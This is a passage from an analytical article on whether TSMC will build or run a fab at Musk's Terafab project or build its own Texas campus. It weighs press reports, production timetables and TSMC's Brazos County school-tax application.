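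The report is reasonable evidence that people near the talks expected TSMC to get a bigger role, but much weaker evidence that Musk had agreed to one. In Taiwanese trade reporting, "supply chain" usually means the companies that sell chipmakers their machines, materials and building services. These companies can hear of a project early, because a chipmaker asks them for prices and delivery dates, but they are less likely to know what Musk would concede on ownership. Many also depend on TSMC for business and may hear mainly its side. Neither Chinese account quotes Musk, SpaceX or TSMC confirming the change, and both include the two men's October statements, which still contradict it.

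### Doubts about a lease

Cailian Press added that people in the industry had never believed in a pure lease. They reasoned that TSMC was already expanding so much that it had no need to rent space from Musk, and that a lease might trigger protections for Intel's intellectual property and cause needless trouble.

The first reason is good as far as it goes, although in October Wei had still been checking whether TSMC could use the capacity.

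The second argument is less convincing. It assumes that Intel has already brought protected methods into the project or has a right to object to a rival, and neither Intel nor SpaceX has published a contract showing either. It is also a poor argument for giving TSMC a larger role instead of a lease, because Intel's methods would hardly be safer with TSMC running the main fab than with TSMC as a tenant in one building.

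The difficulty of the work is a better reason for Musk to soften. The analyst Lu Hsing-chih had argued in early October that Musk's habit of reasoning from "first principles" would work badly for him in chipmaking. According to 曾's account of Lu's comments, Musk would have to develop and make more than a thousand components and precision chemicals, then reach a competitive yield. This criticism is a little unfair, since Musk has said that Terafab would start with standard machines. But he would have to buy those machines, which he has acknowledged is a problem.

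### Musk's dates for test chips and production

Musk gave a new timetable in October, hoping for a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. 凤凰网科技 reported that he called these dates "very aggressive" and that the project was having trouble buying equipment, including the lithography machines that print patterns on wafers.

The test chip would almost certainly come from Tesla's research fab, which it began building in April on the northern part of its Austin campus. Going from the start of construction to a test chip in thirteen or fourteen months would be extremely fast, since Wei estimates that building a fab alone takes at least two years. But a small research fab is easier to finish than a full factory, and producing one working test chip would not require a good yield.

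It is less clear which plant Musk meant by volume production in 2028. The research fab is too small for the phrase to fit well. SpaceX's tax forecast for the Grimes County factory puts taxable property in 2028 at less than 40 percent of the first phase's peak, so at most part of that factory would be running. The 2028 date is also earlier than the 2029 target the press reported in April, though the two dates may refer to different plants.

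Musk's trouble getting equipment may have made TSMC more attractive. Terafab's team had been approaching equipment makers since at least April, according to the Bloomberg report that 박 cited, and TSMC is a far more important customer to those companies than Tesla or SpaceX. But TSMC was short of machines too. It might have to divert some from its own projects to equip a fab at Terafab by 2028, and it would be strange to then let Musk's staff run them.

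The merger of SpaceX and Tesla that Musk endorsed on 20 October could simplify a deal with TSMC, because the two companies would no longer have to agree on how to divide the cost and the chips. The merger would not settle who would run the fab.

### From a Texas campus to Brazos County

TSMC was looking at Texas before its talks with Musk became public. At the start of October, Bloomberg reported that TSMC was considering a campus there in addition to its $265 billion programme in Arizona. Culpan's report on Terafab followed two days later. Later press reports suggested that the TSMC campus would be in the Dallas area.

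A specific site, far south of Dallas, became public on 23 November. The local television station KXXV reported in *TSMC eyes Brazos County for $22.6 billion semiconductor facility* (2026) that TSMC was considering Brazos County, immediately west of Grimes County. Cedar News' *TSMC’s plant could reshape Brazos County’s economy and utilities* (2026) put the site at just over 3,200 acres, or about 13 square kilometres. The land is south of College Station, the home of Texas A&M University.

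TSMC's application to the state describes a factory that would make chips on a 2-nanometre or more advanced process, with construction starting in 2027 and production in 2031. According to *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026), tools and equipment account for about $14 billion of the $22.6 billion, and TSMC has budgeted most of that for 2030. The factory would also have its own mask shop.

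The budget would cover roughly one advanced fab and is less than a fifth of what the six fabs in the Dallas reports would have cost. But 3,200 acres is far more land than one fab needs. TSMC seems to want space for a large campus while asking for help with only the first part, as SpaceX did in Grimes County when it announced a first phase and kept room for three more phases.

The two projects are neighbours, but TSMC's schedule is slower and its promise of jobs in the tax filings is much larger.

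| | TSMC in Brazos County | SpaceX in Grimes County |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $22.6 billion | $16.8 billion for the first phase |
| Jobs promised in state applications | At least 2,099 | 80, across eight applications |
| Estimated saving in school taxes | $354.1 million | About $1.66 billion, for all phases until 2046 |
| Main years for equipment | 2030 | 2028 and 2029, judging by forecast taxable value |
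| Start of production | 2031 | Late 2028 on Musk's target, if he meant this site |
| Freedom to leave | No final decision to build | SpaceX may withdraw on thirty days' notice |

SpaceX promised the state only the legal minimum number of jobs, while TSMC put a realistic number in its application. The gap between the two figures therefore does not mean that TSMC's fab would employ twenty-six times as many people.

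TSMC's dates also make Musk's look very optimistic. TSMC, the world's most experienced foundry, is allowing about four years from the start of construction to production, which is in the middle of Wei's range for building and ramping up a fab. Musk hopes for volume production in Texas more than two years before TSMC expects any production at its new site. TSMC could probably go faster. It has many other fabs to equip first, and a company applying for a tax break has good reason to name a date it can keep. But even if TSMC's schedule were a year shorter, Musk's target would be hard to believe for a large fab.

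### How the tax break works

School districts collect a large part of the property tax in Texas, so a school board has a say in a chip factory. Under the state's Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act, passed in 2023, a company making a large investment can ask for a limit on the property value that a district taxes to pay its running costs. The limit usually exempts half the value of the new property for ten years. The district can still levy its separate tax for repaying debt on the full value.

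The state estimates that TSMC would save $354.1 million in school operating taxes, according to GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026). As a rough check, if the district's operating tax rate is about 0.7 percent, which would be fairly typical for Texas, saving that much over ten years would mean exempting about $5 billion of property a year. That would be half of an average taxable value of about $10 billion. This average would be less than half of what TSMC plans to spend, which is plausible because machines lose value quickly.

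TSMC's tax break is about 1.6 percent of its investment, or about $169,000 for each promised job. SpaceX's $1.66 billion benefit is about 1.5 percent of the roughly $112 billion that all four phases of Terafab might cost. So although SpaceX's benefit is nearly five times as large in dollars, the state is not obviously treating either company better.

The Texas legislature has put more than $1.5 billion into incentives to attract chipmakers since 2023, according to *Texas’ bite of the microchip industry is growing* (Cobler, July 2026). A second advanced chip campus next to Terafab would fit that policy, though both sites would need technicians and building crews from the same region.

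The comptroller, the elected official who manages the state's finances, reviews each application first. The comptroller had recommended TSMC's by 26 November, only days after the plan became public, so TSMC had presumably applied some time earlier. KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026) reported the recommendation on 2 December.

Besides the recommendation, a tax-break agreement needs approval from the governor and the College Station school district. The site is in the district but outside the city limits, in an area where the city has some planning powers, as KXXV explained in *TSMC seeks school tax break for proposed College Station semiconductor campus* (2026). The district scheduled a public hearing for 10 December at 5 p.m. Brazos County was also calling a meeting for residents, according to the station's *Town hall set as Brazos County considers potential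 TSMC chip facility* (2026).

TSMC may not build in Texas even if every official approves. It told the press in late November that it was still evaluating the investment. Mencinger (2026), in *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*, described Arizona as a lower priority for further expansion while TSMC looked at Texas. TSMC already has fabs, staff and suppliers in Arizona, so it could realistically expand there instead.

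TSMC also had a legal reason to present Arizona as an option until Texas signed. To recommend an application, the comptroller has to find that the tax break is a compelling factor in a competitive choice of site, and that the company would not otherwise make the investment in Texas. A company that had already settled on Brazos County would find that difficult to argue. TSMC's interest in Arizona may still be sincere.

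### What the application reveals about Terafab

The application's reported terms describe a factory for TSMC itself, and none of them depends on Terafab. Downing's headline for Tom's Hardware placed the site "just one county over from Musk’s Terafab", which is a fair description of its location but not evidence of a contract.

An application for this tax break mainly covers property, investment, jobs and dates. If SpaceX had promised to buy half the fab's output, TSMC would not necessarily have to mention it. The application is therefore better evidence of what TSMC plans to build than of whose chips it would make.

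The application does show that TSMC was serious enough about Texas to choose land and draw up a yearly budget, and that it had a way to build near Terafab without giving Musk any control. Beyond that, any account of how the application relates to the Terafab talks is inference. TSMC may want its own campus instead of a deal with Musk, alongside one, or to get better terms from him.

### A substitute for a deal

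The argument for seeing the Brazos site as a substitute for Terafab is that it would give TSMC almost everything it could want from Terafab. TSMC would own the land and run the fab, so nobody could dispute who the operator was. It could protect its recipes and its customers' designs, and its own mask shop would help protect the designs. Lu had argued that Musk's companies would be ordinary customers of a fab that TSMC paid for. At the Brazos site that would be true in law as well as in practice, if they bought any chips from it.

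Cailian Press said on 3 November, in a general remark about TSMC's expansion, that the company had no need to rent Musk's land. That point is also stronger now, because by the end of the month TSMC had picked out 13 square kilometres in the next county.

The order of events makes it unlikely that TSMC turned to Brazos County because negotiations with Musk had failed. Bloomberg reported the Texas campus before Musk or Wei had said anything about the talks, and on 15 October Wei said TSMC was looking in Texas because of what its large American customers were asking for. The site could still become a substitute if the talks fail later, but that would not be the plan's purpose.

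A fab that opens in 2031 would also be a poor replacement for what Musk wants, because he expected chips to run short by 2029 or early 2030. TSMC's new fab would open at least a year after that and would then need time to reach full output.

### A bargaining move

Applying costs far less than building a factory. Because TSMC has budgeted most of the equipment for 2030, it could begin construction and still delay the largest purchases for about three years. In the meantime, Musk would know that TSMC could expand in Texas without him. That would help TSMC insist on running any fab they shared, or on SpaceX paying more of the cost.

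However, there is little sign that Musk was the intended audience. TSMC's bargaining position was already strong in October. It was also negotiating with Texas over $354.1 million and could use Arizona as leverage in those talks. The budget, which includes a mask shop and 2,099 jobs, is more detailed than a threat would need to be.

If, as DIGITIMES reported, Musk was already willing in early November to let TSMC build and run the fab, TSMC did not need to put more pressure on him over control three weeks later. It might still have wanted a better price, since the investment shares were undecided. But the tax application must have taken longer than three weeks to prepare, so TSMC cannot have started it in response to whatever Musk was offering in November.

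### A complement to one

TSMC could go ahead in Brazos County and still make a deal with Musk. The simplest deal would be the customer arrangement that 钛媒体 described on 3 October, in which SpaceX would invest in the Brazos fab or guarantee to buy its chips. Musk and Wei would each run his own factory, so neither would have to retract anything he has said. Musk could also package TSMC's chips at Terafab if he got the packaging part of the factory working first.

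TSMC could take on a fab at Terafab as well as its own campus. The timing would work because SpaceX will probably equip its first phase before TSMC equips the Brazos fab. The sites are in neighbouring counties, so engineers could ramp up the first fab and then the second without moving house. The main obstacle is that TSMC is already building many fabs elsewhere, and a delay at Terafab in Grimes County would leave it ramping up two Texas fabs at once.

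The complementary reading fits the evidence best. Wei explained the Texas search and the Terafab talks separately, the press knew of a campus plan before those talks, and DIGITIMES claimed that the talks were still going on in November. Supplying Musk from Brazos County would be easier, because TSMC and Musk would not have to share a site. Running a fab at Terafab would suit Musk better, because it might give him chips a year or two before 2031, but only if SpaceX finished the building on time and TSMC could get the machines.
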